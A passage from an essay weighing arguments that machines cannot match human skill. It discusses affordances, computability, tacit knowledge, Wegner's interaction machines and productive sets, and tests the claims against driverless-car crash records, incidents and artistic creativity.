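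Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, discuss a similar picture from a standard AI textbook, which defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. They accept that this definition covers organisms, because it leaves open what happens between perceiving and acting. They object to the usual further assumption that an algorithm determines the action from the perception. In their view, an algorithm's outputs follow entirely from its inputs, while an organism's actions come partly from "the historicity of internal organization".

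A commenter in the forum thread *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replies that this phrase is an obscure way of saying "memory", and that language models have plenty of it in their weights and in the text they are processing. This is a little unfair, because Roli and colleagues mean more than stored information. They argue that organisms continually build and repair their own parts, and that this gives them goals of their own. But self-repair affects what an organism does by changing its internal state, and a policy already allows for changes of state. Influences that a person doesn't sense, such as a drug in her drink, can count as extra inputs or as chance.

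A deeper objection is that a person lives through only one history, while a policy needs a value for every history she might have had. Someone could deny that there is any fact, or even any probability, about what she would have done in the others. But a machine can match her skill without copying her. It needs a policy that does as well as she does, and such a policy exists as long as at least one acceptable action is available in each history.

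### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman's main argument concerns affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. A step affords climbing, and a locked door prevents entry. A screwdriver is for tightening screws, but it can also open a can of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a wine rack or something to crack coconuts on.

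Roli and colleagues call the number of uses "indefinite", meaning that nobody can state the uses in advance, not that there are infinitely many. The uses depend on people's goals and on what else is available, and both keep changing. One use also can't be deduced from another. For example, the fact that an engine block makes a good paperweight doesn't imply that its corners will open a coconut. Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm can only make deductions within the categories its programmer gave it, so it can't discover a truly new use. Since organisms do discover new uses, the researchers conclude that some behaviour of organisms is not Turing-computable and that AGI is impossible for any system equivalent to a Turing machine.

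That conclusion could still mean that people's behaviour is a non-computable function. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, go further, arguing that set theory doesn't apply to uses at all. They say that a screwdriver has no particular number of uses. In 1265 nobody could have used one to short an electrical connection, and nobody now knows what uses people will find over the next thousand years. Two sets are identical if and only if they have the same members, and Kauffman and Roli say we can't establish once and for all what the uses of a screwdriver are. If the uses don't form a set, no function can have uses as its inputs or outputs, because a function maps one set to another.

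Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, apply the same idea to perception. They distinguish a "small world", in which every problem is already well defined, from the "large world" that organisms inhabit. An animal in a large world must pick out the features that matter before it can solve a problem, and nobody can specify the features that might matter as a mathematical set. Using an algorithm to choose the features leads to an infinite regress, because something must first choose what that algorithm considers. They conclude that the problem of relevance never arises for algorithms.

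### The same signals in new situations

The obvious reply is that a policy takes signals as its inputs, not uses or relevant features, and the possible sequences of signals form a definite set even if the possible uses don't. A camera with a fixed number of pixels can photograph an object that didn't exist when the camera was built. Similarly, someone who shorts a circuit with a screwdriver perceives the tool and the circuit through patterns of light, sound and touch, and acts with muscles that people already had in 1265.

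Kauffman and Roli allow that set theory holds for real numbers, because one can write them as sequences of symbols from "a predefined and finite alphabet". They say uses are different because future uses don't yet have names. But digital sensor readings are also sequences of symbols from a fixed, finite alphabet, and nobody has to name a use to record what it looks like.

They also consider the objection that a sufficiently detailed description of the universe would cover every new use. They reply that people could explain a new use after it appeared, but couldn't have predicted it. This may well be true, but a function can exist even if no one can predict its values, as the halting function does.

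These authors would probably answer that meaning matters, not signals. Kauffman and Roli mention Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library, which contains every possible 410-page book. A real book differs from a random string of letters because a reader finds meaning in it, and that meaning isn't in the letters. On this view, the set of all possible signals is like the library because it includes every signal without picking out the meaningful ones. Jaeger and colleagues also ask how a limited being in a large world would come to have a fixed set of channels for perception.

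Evolution gave people their channels, and engineers give robots theirs. People extend their senses with microscopes and Geiger counters, but what these detect still reaches them through their eyes and ears. The point about meaning is more serious, because a function from signals to actions doesn't explain how anything comes to matter to an agent. But the function premise requires only that such a function exist, and one can exist whether or not whatever computes it finds anything meaningful.

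Anyone who has to find a good function still has the difficulty of working out what is relevant. Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to open coconuts with only an engine block. By moving at random, it might discover that the block is hard and sharp, but it wouldn't know that this property matters and that moving to the left doesn't. If success takes several steps and none of them looks like progress, the robot can only rely on luck. The example shows that a good function can be hard to find, but not that none exists.

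The argument also underestimates what general knowledge can do. Roli and colleagues allow that a program could work out the coconut trick if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. These are ordinary facts about the world rather than a list of uses, and a program with many such facts can derive uses that no programmer thought of. Roli and colleagues would say that those uses were already implicit in the facts, so they aren't new. As with Mappouras and Rossides's argument, that standard would also rule out new discoveries by people who knew the same facts. A robotics review, *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance*, assumes the opposite, that insight into new uses must be computable from stored memories of objects and actions. Engineers can test this assumption by building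 robots.

These critics don't deny that algorithms can imitate organisms to some extent. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, while algorithms cannot. Roli and colleagues acknowledge a "quite serious" objection that their argument might have no practical importance, because observers may be unable to tell a sophisticated imitation from true agency. They answer that their account explains more about living things, including how organisms maintain and repair themselves. That may be a good reason to accept the account in biology, but the target premise concerns how well a machine performs, so a sufficiently good imitation would satisfy that premise.

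### A table of every possible history

A small example shows both how strong and how weak the function premise is. Take a camera with a grid of 10 by 10 squares, each of which registers either black or white. One image consists of 100 such values, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible images, or about 10³⁰. At 10 frames a second, one second of video consists of 1,000 values. The number of possible one-second histories is therefore

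(2¹⁰⁰)¹⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰¹

A table could have a row for each of these histories, with an action written in each row. Including rows for shorter histories would add almost nothing to its length. An agent could look up what the camera has recorded so far and take the action in that row. The table doesn't need to list the agent's own past actions, because the earlier rows already determine them. If the policy involves chance, each row can hold probabilities, rounded to more decimal places than anyone could check.

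The table is finite, so the function it represents is computable, whatever actions it contains. This holds even for scenes nobody has ever seen. Suppose the best response to some one-second scene is to use a screwdriver in a way no one has thought of. That scene has a row, and some version of the table has the right movement in it. Every functionalisable skill is therefore computable for an agent with digital sensors and a limited running time, even if nobody can list the uses in advance.

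The table would be too large for anyone to build. Kauffman and Roli put the number of particles in the universe at about 10⁸⁰. Even if every particle could store one row, the table would need about 10²²¹ universes. For a minute of video from the same camera, the number of possible histories has 18,062 digits. A human eye takes in far more than the camera's 100 black or white squares.

Knowing that the table exists is also not enough to know which actions belong in it. The proof that the function is computable holds whether the table's responses are brilliant or useless. The row for a scene contains the right movement only if a person or process has already worked out what to do.

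A skill that needs an enormous table may still have a short program. If the task is to press a button whenever more than half the squares in the latest image are white, a few lines of code can replace all 10³⁰¹ rows. Most possible tables have no short program, because there are far more tables than short programs. Human skills must be exceptions, since a brain weighing about 1.4 kilograms handles many more possible inputs than the table does. A compact physical device can therefore have these skills, but engineers may not be able to find an equally compact program.

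In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used a similar table to make a point about intelligence. He imagined programmers listing every typed conversation, up to a fixed length, in which everything one party says makes sense. Each time an interrogator types something, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line from it. If an hour of typing comes to 10,000 characters on a keyboard with 50 keys, the programmers would have to sort through 50¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, a number with 16,990 digits.

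Block's machine would hold a sensible conversation for an hour, but he thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because all the intelligence belonged to the programmers who chose the conversations. He concluded that intelligence depends on how something produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. His example supports the function premise, since it describes a policy for sensible conversation of limited length. It also suggests that a machine could match people at every task and still not be intelligent in the way people are. This doesn't affect definitions of AGI based on performance, but it matters to anyone who wants AGI to involve understanding.

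### Whether anyone can model the brain

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, set out their case against AGI roughly as follows.

1. AGI requires technology at least as intelligent as humans.
2. The only way to build it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
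4. No such model is possible for a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.

They conclude that AGI is impossible and compare it to a perpetual motion machine. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but they argue that nobody can use those laws to calculate the behaviour of a complex system. They say this behaviour depends on more than the last step or two, and that averaging it over time or space loses information. They treat turbulence in a fluid as one of the simplest examples. They also apply the argument to animals such as crows and to any kind of AI software that people might invent.

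This argument doesn't show that human behaviour isn't a function. If behaviour depends on a long history, a policy takes the whole history as its input. Landgrebe and Smith instead claim that nobody can describe the brain's function accurately enough to run it on a computer.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport rejects the second step, that AGI requires emulating a brain. One system simulates another's behaviour if it computes the same function by any method, and emulates it if it also works the same way internally, for example by using the same algorithm. A calculator that multiplies by repeated addition simulates one that uses long multiplication, but doesn't emulate it. AGI needs at most simulation, and Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that we still don't understand feathers, but we can fly. AGI also doesn't have to simulate any one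 person's brain, only to perform somewhere within the range of human ability.

Landgrebe and Smith also require a model to be more accurate than people are. They argue that exact prediction is necessary because the errors of an approximate model of a complex system grow exponentially. But such a model can fail to predict a particular system and still behave like a system of the same kind. A weather simulation, for instance, soon departs from the actual weather but can still produce realistic weather. Similarly, an exact copy of a person's brain would soon have different thoughts from the original because of small differences in noise and surroundings, but it would still be as intelligent.

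Rapaport points out that every model leaves out most of the world, including the models people carry in their heads. Landgrebe and Smith expect a conversation program to fail because it will sometimes ask a routine question in an emergency or miss a pun, but people also make these mistakes. Such mistakes matter for AGI only if a machine would make them much more often than people do or with worse consequences.

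Rapaport's other objection concerns the fourth step. "No such model is possible" could mean that nobody knows how to make one, or that logic rules one out. Landgrebe and Smith claim the stronger meaning and cite the halting problem as an example of such an impossibility, but Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book. Landgrebe and Smith argue that a solution would take a discovery more far-reaching than calculus, and that physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought it would never come. This is evidence that the problem is very hard, but not a proof that it can't be solved. One of the textbooks on complex systems that they rely on also describes such systems as algorithmic.

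Landgrebe and Smith could accept that they have no logical proof and still be right that machines will never rule the world, because engineers might never manage to build such machines. But they then need evidence about what engineers can achieve, and some of it has gone against them. They wrote that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. ChatGPT's developers had not modelled a brain, yet soon after it appeared, Rapaport noted that it arguably did respond appropriately, although he agreed with Landgrebe and Smith that it didn't understand what it was saying.

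### What it takes to have the function

People who say that a skill "is just a function" or "can't be reduced to a function" often don't specify which of three questions they are answering: whether a function that describes the skill exists, whether someone can write a program for it, or whether a machine can learn it from examples or experience.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. People recognise faces without being able to explain how, and for decades programmers tried to write rules for it by hand with limited success. Neural networks then learned to do it well from large numbers of photographs. So a machine can learn a function that nobody knows how to write down. Conversely, a programmer can write a short program that scrambles messages with a secret key, but if the scrambling method is good, nobody can feasibly learn it from examples of its output. For the halting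 function, only the first claim is true, because the function is well defined but no program can compute it.

Kauffman and Roli's argument about sets challenges the claim that a function exists, and it succeeds at most for functions defined on uses, not for functions defined on signals. Landgrebe and Smith mainly challenge the claim that someone can write the function down. Defenders of AGI can also confuse these claims when they argue that because a function exists, a large enough neural network will learn it. Bishop quotes the AI researcher François Chollet's warning that for most tasks, either no neural network of practical size works, or one exists but may not be learnable. The gap between computable and practical functions can be large even for a 10-by-10 camera, since every policy for one second of its video is computable but almost none of them would fit in the universe.

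## Driving as a test case

Critics have given two reasons for thinking that machines couldn't drive. Some said that no algorithm could do it, because traffic keeps changing while the algorithm runs. Others said that nobody could write the rules for it, because drivers don't know what rules they follow. Driverless cars have carried paying passengers in Phoenix since 2020, so we can now check both arguments against experience.

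### Wegner's drive home

Peter Wegner, a computer scientist at Brown University, made the first argument. In *The Paradigm Shift from Algorithms to Interaction* (Wegner 1996), he claimed that no algorithm can carry out an interactive task such as driving home from work. He repeated the claim the next year (Wegner 1997).

In Wegner's narrow sense, an algorithm receives all its input before it starts, has no contact with the world while it runs, and delivers its output at the end. Turing's 1936 machines fit this description, since nobody writes on the tape during a run. A driver who worked this way would have to decide every movement of the wheel and pedals before leaving the car park, then drive home "without looking out of the window".

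Wegner defined an interaction machine as a Turing machine that can also take input and produce output while it runs. He argued that such machines can do things no Turing machine can, because the outside world can always add another input to those already written on a finite tape. He concluded that the Church–Turing thesis no longer holds once "computable" covers interaction.

*Paraconsistency of Interactive Computation* (Goldin and Wegner, 2002) works through the driving example. An automatic car has to get from work to home, and its output is a series of signals to the controls. If all its input comes in advance, the car needs a map of every pothole and grain of sand, because tiny differences can grow until they change its course. It also needs to know the weather, since wind pushes the car and shifts the sand. Worst of all, it needs to know the future movements of every pedestrian and driver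 it might meet. Goldin and Wegner say that expecting anyone to compute those movements beforehand amounts to fatalism, the doctrine that people are powerless to change events.

A car with a video camera can solve the problem because it can respond to each image as it arrives. A prerecorded videotape of the road would usually fail, since the camera's images depend partly on how the car has just steered. Goldin and Wegner conclude that interaction is a more powerful kind of computation because it solves problems that algorithms can't.

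They extended the case in *The Interactive Nature of Computing* (2008), which disputes the claim that a Turing machine can do anything a computer can do. In *Challenges On The Interactive Nature of Computing*, crguezl quotes the paper's central contrast between a closed box that turns a finite input into a finite output in a finite time and processes that may never end and whose inputs and outputs alternate. Operating systems, web services and intelligent agents are examples of such processes. The 2008 paper models them as persistent Turing machines, which keep the contents of their working tape from one input to the next.

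### When the input arrives

Goldin and Wegner are right that no fixed sequence of movements will get a car home through traffic. A car with a camera can do things that a car with only a map can't because it has different information, whereas the Church–Turing thesis is about what a device can work out from the information it has. A person would also crash if they drove home blindfolded or steered by a videotape of yesterday's journey.

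A program that reads its sensors step by step computes a policy, a function from its history so far to its next action. The policy's value is to brake if the camera shows a child and to carry on if the road is clear, so the program doesn't have to predict whether a child will run into the road. The charge of fatalism is therefore mistaken, because the function has a value for every way the drive might go, whether or not anyone knows which way it will go. The videotape fails because it contains only one history, which stops matching the road as soon as the car steers differently.

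Wegner's other examples have the same explanation. He pointed out that a request for a bank balance gives different results on different days, depending on deposits and withdrawals. But a policy takes the whole history as its input, and calculating the balance from past transactions takes only addition and subtraction. *Computation Environments, An Interactive Semantics for Turing Machines* (2012) makes a similar point about persistent Turing machines. These may give different outputs for the same input string, but the function they compute from whole histories is still computable.

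Wegner also described a machine that repeats every message it receives. Someone who knows no chess could use it to play two masters at once, copying each one's moves onto the other's board, and would win half the games. He thought this machine had richer behaviour than any Turing machine. But its program is only two lines long, and the masters choose all the moves.

Wegner and Eugene Eberbach made similar claims in 2004. *Are there new models of computation*, Cockshott and Michaelson's 2007 reply, sets out what a refutation of the Church–Turing thesis would need. A challenger would have to show that a new machine can decide a problem that no Turing machine can decide, or at least that it can confirm every "yes" answer to a problem for which no Turing machine can do so. It would be better still to identify whole classes of such problems, with a standard example of each. The machine would also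 have to be physically buildable. Driving home doesn't meet these conditions, since nobody has shown how a car that can do it could also tell which programs halt.

Cockshott and Michaelson also argue directly that the two kinds of machine are equivalent. Suppose a computer learns from a teacher who types at a teletype, which also punches each keystroke onto paper tape. At the end of the computer's working life, someone feeds the whole tape to an identical computer with the same starting program. The second computer passes through the same states and gives the same outputs, although its entire input was ready before it began.

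Goldin and Wegner could answer that the tape exists only after the lessons end, so it could not be used to drive a car home tonight. That is true, but it concerns when the information becomes available. The second computer does the same calculations as the first and can compute nothing that the first cannot.

Cockshott and Michaelson also show how to convert an ordinary Turing machine into a persistent one. They start with a machine that has separate tapes for input, output and working, and replace each halt instruction with one that returns the machine to its starting state and leaves the working tape unchanged. The converted machine is still a Turing machine, but it never halts, and it reads each new input with all its earlier results still available.

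Driving can also take this form. As an exercise, crguezl asks readers to describe a Turing machine that drives home. It has separate input tapes for the map, the weather report, the camera images and the wheel data, and output tapes for the steering wheel angle and the pedal pressure. Because data can arrive at any moment, the machine is allowed to keep its head still. It can wait for data by using a row in its table that keeps the head in place while the square is blank.

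Strictly speaking, a machine whose tape changes during the run isn't the one Turing defined in 1936. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow accepts this, but adds in *Principles of Problem Solving* (2006) that the original machine also lacks random-access memory and multiple processors, yet can simulate machines that have them. Aaronson's *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine* draws a comparison with a machine that toasts bread. Nobody ever thought a Turing machine could make toast without a toaster, but once someone connects one, the machine can easily handle the toaster's internal logic. Cameras and steering motors are peripherals in the same sense as the toaster.

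Goldin defended the work in the comments under Fortnow's post, asking how it could be both wrong, as some critics said, and trivial, as others did. The critics were probably responding to two different claims. One is that a machine sealed off from the world can't respond to it, which is true and fairly obvious. The other is that a machine in contact with the world computes something non-computable, which is a much bigger claim that the driving example doesn't support.

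The obvious claim still matters in practice. Cockshott and Michaelson consider a computer whose startup chip holds 2¹⁹ bits, about half a million. If the computer never receives any input, everything it stores and prints can contain hardly more information than the chip did, in the sense that a program of about that length could reproduce all of it. A computer with a keyboard or a network connection has no such limit. Likewise, a sealed computer cannot work out by calculation that a lorry has broken down on the bridge.

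In 1939 Turing described a machine that can query an unspecified outside source, which he called an oracle, and Wegner cites this as a precedent. *Practical intractability* (2012) objects that Wegner and his co-authors confuse what a machine can compute by itself with what it can compute relative to such a source. If an oracle supplied values of the halting function, a machine could pass them on, just as the chess machine passes on moves. So if something in traffic were non-computable, a car could react to it without computing it, and the same would be true of a human driver.

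### Rules that drivers can't state

A policy for driving can exist without anyone being able to find it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi's classic reason for thinking that some skills resist description is that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he explained that cyclists stay upright by turning the handlebars towards the side on which they are falling. For a given tilt, the sharpness of the turn has to be inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and knowing it doesn't help anyone learn to ride. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he similarly argued that no amount of schooling in the theory of the car can replace a driver's skill.

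Polanyi's own example shows that a skill can be tacit and still have an exact description. Polanyi could state the rule that the cyclist follows but can't put into words, and it fits in one sentence.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, took the idea further in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They described five stages in learning a skill and illustrated them with driving, both in this book and in later papers.

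| Stage | What the driver does |
|---|---|
| Novice | Changes gear at a fixed speed, whatever the road is like |
| Advanced beginner | Also listens to the engine to judge when to change |
| Competent | Weighs speed, road surface and hurry on a bend, then decides whether to slow down |
| Proficient | Feels at once that the car is going too fast, then decides whether to brake or ease off |
| Expert | Eases off without deciding anything |

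On this account, people rely on rules only in the early stages of learning. An expert has stopped applying them, rather than learning to apply them faster, and responds to the situation as a whole, drawing on her experience of thousands of similar ones. If someone asks for her rules, she can only give the ones she learned as a beginner. If so, a program made of such rules would never get past competence.

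The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane applied a similar idea to the labour market in *The New Division of Labor* (2004). They expected computers to take over work that people could describe in rules. Their example of work that would stay with people was turning left across oncoming traffic, because a driver handles many sights and sounds in a way that is very hard to put into rules. The evidence at the time supported them. In March 2004, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held a desert race for driverless cars, and the best vehicle covered a little over 7 miles of the 142-mile course. The following year, five vehicles completed a course of similar length.

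Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write out what a driver does at a left turn, but engineers had another way to get a program to do it. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University had built ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer from examples of a person driving. One version took in a 30-by-32-pixel camera image, passed it through four intermediate units, and selected one of 30 steering directions. Training gradually adjusted its connection strengths, about 4,000 in all, until the network's steering agreed with the driver's, which took a few minutes of driving. The network then steered a vehicle along public highways.

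Neither Pomerleau nor the driver had to state a rule for following a road. The trained network was still an algorithm, because multiplying pixel values by fixed numbers and adding the products is as mechanical as long multiplication. As with recognising faces, a function can exist even when people can't state its rules, so asking them is a poor way to find it.

Learning from examples is also difficult, because good drivers stay in their lane and recordings of them contain almost no examples of how to get back into it. Pomerleau had to create such examples by shifting the camera images sideways and calculating the steering needed to return to the lane. ALVINN also only steered. It couldn't turn left across traffic or interpret traffic lights.

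The Dreyfus brothers recognised that their main objection did not apply to neural networks. In their 1988 essay, *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, they welcomed networks as a way to get skilled behaviour without a theory of the skill. But they doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared people's sense of which situations are alike. This is a doubt about whether machines can learn the function, and road tests can provide evidence on it.

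The sociologist Harry Collins raised a different doubt in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). He thought a machine could learn to balance on a bicycle, since balance depends on bodies and physics, but he saw riding through traffic as a different problem because it depends on social conventions. Road users catch each other's eye, wave each other through and bend the rules in ways that differ between cities and change over time. Collins argued that people pick up such knowledge only by living in a society, and that nobody knows how to make a machine do so.

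Conventions do show up in behaviour, however. If drivers in one city edge forward at a junction to claim their turn, recordings from that city will show it, and a network can learn to predict it without understanding why drivers do it. If the custom changes, the network needs new recordings. A person who moves abroad also has to learn the local habits, but usually needs far fewer examples. Collins's argument therefore gives more reason to expect trouble in unfamiliar places and unusual encounters than in ordinary traffic that a company has recorded for years.

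### The crash record

The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*) covers all of Waymo's driving without a human driver through January 2025, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

The crash data came from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Waymo supplied the mileage. For comparison, the researchers estimated how often human drivers crash in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. They adjusted the human figures for minor injury crashes that people never report to the police.

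Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving a reported injury, an airbag deployment, or an apparent serious injury. The biggest difference was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions, the setting of Levy and Murnane's left turn. Injury crashes of this kind were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those with an airbag deployment were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Waymo did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types the researchers compared.

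The estimated reduction for serious injuries was 85%, but that figure is much less precise because it is based on only a few crashes. Waymo later reported on its website a 91% reduction for serious injuries over 127 million miles up to September 2025, and an 80% reduction for crashes with any injury.

Everyone who wrote the 2025 paper worked for Waymo. The regulator's crash reports are public, so outsiders can check that half of the comparison, but choosing the human benchmark involves more judgement. Insurance claims offer a partial check. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, found nine property damage claims and two injury claims in 25.3 million driverless miles. Human drivers would have produced about 78 and 26. Insurers have a financial interest in getting such numbers right, though Waymo took part in this study too.

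The benchmark also includes people who drive drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A sober and attentive driver crashes less than the average, so the record doesn't establish that Waymo's cars beat good drivers by the same margin. The record is also weak evidence about deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles, which is too few to show a difference.

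### Failures on the road

Accident investigations show more than averages do about where driverless cars go wrong. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and each time it changed the classification it discarded the record of her earlier movements. Its designers hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver, who was supposed to be watching the road, was looking at her phone.

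The car's software computed a bad function when a better one was available. Its failure looks like the one that Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman predict for algorithms, which in their view can't go beyond the categories that programmers give them. But a program that kept the record of her movements could have detected from the same signals that something was moving into the car's path, and braked without identifying what it was.

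In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a collision is normally sensible, but a human driver would have known not to do it here. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

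Waymo's trouble with school buses is harder to reconcile with the argument from tacit skill, because its cars could make left turns, whose rules nobody can state, but broke a rule that every learner knows and that takes one sentence to state. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign out. The school district in Austin counted 19 times in the autumn of 2025 when a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped bus, some of them after a software update meant to prevent it. NHTSA opened an investigation that October, and in December Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles.

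On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out many of the traffic lights. Waymo taxis stopped in the streets and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes sends staff a request to confirm what it has detected, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies came too slowly. Human drivers also make mistakes at dark junctions, but they don't all rely on the same staff, while cars that share one policy can all fail at the same time.

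Remote staff complicate the claim that a program does the driving. Waymo says that they answer questions and suggest routes but don't steer, and that the car can reject their suggestions. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 of them were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars. At that ratio they can't be driving the cars, but they may well be deciding some of the hardest cases. Cruise's chief executive said in 2023 that its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time. A car that needs a person for even 1% of its decisions hasn't matched a human driver across the whole task, and crash statistics alone can't show how it would perform without that help.

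### Demanding a proof

Landgrebe and Smith argue against AGI on the grounds that nobody can model complex systems. They ask for a driving system with the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. A good driving record can't provide it, because the car may still meet a situation it hasn't met before.

The arithmetic of road testing partly supports them. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If the cars killed at the human rate, the chance of no deaths in n miles would be about e^(−0.0000000109n), which falls to 5% at about 275 million miles. Even a test that long would give only a statistical bound for the conditions in which the cars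 had driven, and any important change to the software would weaken it.

Rapaport replies that human drivers don't meet the standard of proof either. If proof is a condition for being able to drive, then no person can drive. A 17-year-old gets her licence after an examiner watches her drive for less than an hour, and nobody proves that she will brake in time for every child.

This reply is enough for the parity argument, because the target premise requires only that machines match humans. It doesn't settle how safe driverless cars should be before a city allows them. People may reasonably demand more of a machine when one faulty update can reach thousands of cars overnight, or when there is no driver to blame. These are reasons for a stricter licensing standard, but a machine that failed it could still drive as well as a person.

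### Driving anywhere

The engineering body SAE International classes a car that drives itself under stated conditions as level 4, and one that can drive itself wherever a person could as level 5. Waymo's taxis are at level 4. They work inside areas that the company has mapped in detail, and it can withdraw them in bad weather. Waymo therefore chose where and when the 56.7 million miles were driven. The matched benchmark allows for this by comparing those miles with human driving in the same cities, but it doesn't estimate how the taxis would perform in other conditions, such as on a farm track in a snowstorm.

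Within those limits, the evidence goes against the original claims. Computers that read sensors drive people home from work, which Wegner said no algorithm could do, and they turn left across traffic. Someone could defend Wegner's claim by insisting that a program with a camera isn't an algorithm, but it would then be a claim about the definition of "algorithm".

Whether the same methods will work on every road depends on how well what they learn in one place transfers to another. A driver with a few years' experience can hire a car in a country she has never visited and get through her first roundabout, slowly, even with the wheel on the unfamiliar side. By early 2026 Waymo was operating in about ten American metropolitan areas, which suggests that much of what its cars learn in one city carries over to the next. Those cities share a language, a highway code and much of their road culture.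 London, where Waymo announced in October 2025 that it planned to operate, is a harder test of Collins's argument, since its drivers keep to the left and often settle who goes first in a narrow street by flashing their headlights.

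## Making art as a test case

People who doubt that machines can match humans often point to art rather than driving, because nobody has a check for a poem or a painting comparable to seeing whether a car got home without hitting anything. Some logicians have argued that artistic quality is a non-computable function. Other critics say art isn't a function at all.

### Beauty as something nobody can list

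Myhill (1952), in *Some Philosophical Implications of Mathematical Logic*, sorted concepts into three classes according to what a mechanical procedure can list.

| Class | What a procedure can list | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Both the things that fall under the concept and the things that don't | Even numbers |
| Constructive | Only the things that fall under it | Programs that eventually stop |
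| Prospective | Neither | True statements of arithmetic |

With an effective concept, one can settle any case by waiting, because everything eventually turns up on either the list of things that fit the concept or the list of things that don't. With a constructive concept, waiting settles only the positive cases, as with the halting problem. Gödel's theorem implies that no procedure lists exactly the true statements of arithmetic. No procedure lists exactly the false ones either, because putting "not" in front of each would give a list of the truths.

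Myhill placed beauty in the prospective class, meaning he thought no procedure could generate all beautiful things and nothing else, or all things that aren't beautiful and nothing else. This classification rests on theorems in arithmetic, but applying it to beauty is an analogy, since a proof would need an exact definition of beauty.

Later writers used a more precise idea, the productive set. A set is productive if there is a computable method that takes any program listing only members of the set and finds a member it doesn't list. The programs that run forever when given their own text form such a set, and the method is the one behind the program K in Penrose's argument. Given a program L that lists only members of this set, we can write a program K that takes a text, stops if L ever lists it, and otherwise runs forever. L can't list K's own text, because K would then stop on that text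 and not belong to the set. So K runs forever on its own text and is a member of the set that L doesn't list.

This appealed to people thinking about art because a good writer can take a recipe for a good detective story and use it to write a good story that breaks the recipe. For example, readers of detective stories assumed they could trust the narrator until Agatha Christie made the narrator the murderer.

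But the method for finding the missing member is an algorithm. A machine can apply it to any list of members, add the result, and apply it again to the longer list. Starting from an empty list, it can repeat this forever without adding anything that doesn't belong. So if good stories formed a productive set, some program could write infinitely many good stories and no bad ones. It would never write every good story, but no human writer does that either.

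In *Thinking May Be More Than Computing* (1986), the computer scientist Peter Kugel suggested that if some parts of thinking are uncomputable, psychologists can still model them on ordinary computers by letting the computers do more than compute in the strict sense. One way is to let a machine change its answer any finite number of times without ever signaling that it has finished.

Suppose a critic is learning from examples what makes a good sonnet. She goes down a list of possible rules and adopts the first one that fits every sonnet she has seen. When a new sonnet contradicts the rule, she moves on to the next one that fits. If the list contains a correct rule, she will eventually reach one and keep it, though she will never be certain it is correct. A machine can do the same. It can even recognise the programs in the productive set above, by answering "runs forever" at first and changing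 its answer if the program stops.

This lack of finality makes the method useless to a programmer who needs to know now whether a program will stop. It matters less in criticism, where verdicts change anyway. *Moby-Dick* sold poorly in Herman Melville's lifetime, and critics only began to treat it as a masterpiece in the 1920s. In a later paper, *You Don't Need a Hypercomputer to Evaluate an Uncomputable Function*, Kugel says he believes minds can evaluate functions that no machine can compute, but that computers can too if people let them use methods other than computing. His work therefore gives no reason to think people have an advantage over machines.

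### Which stories are interesting

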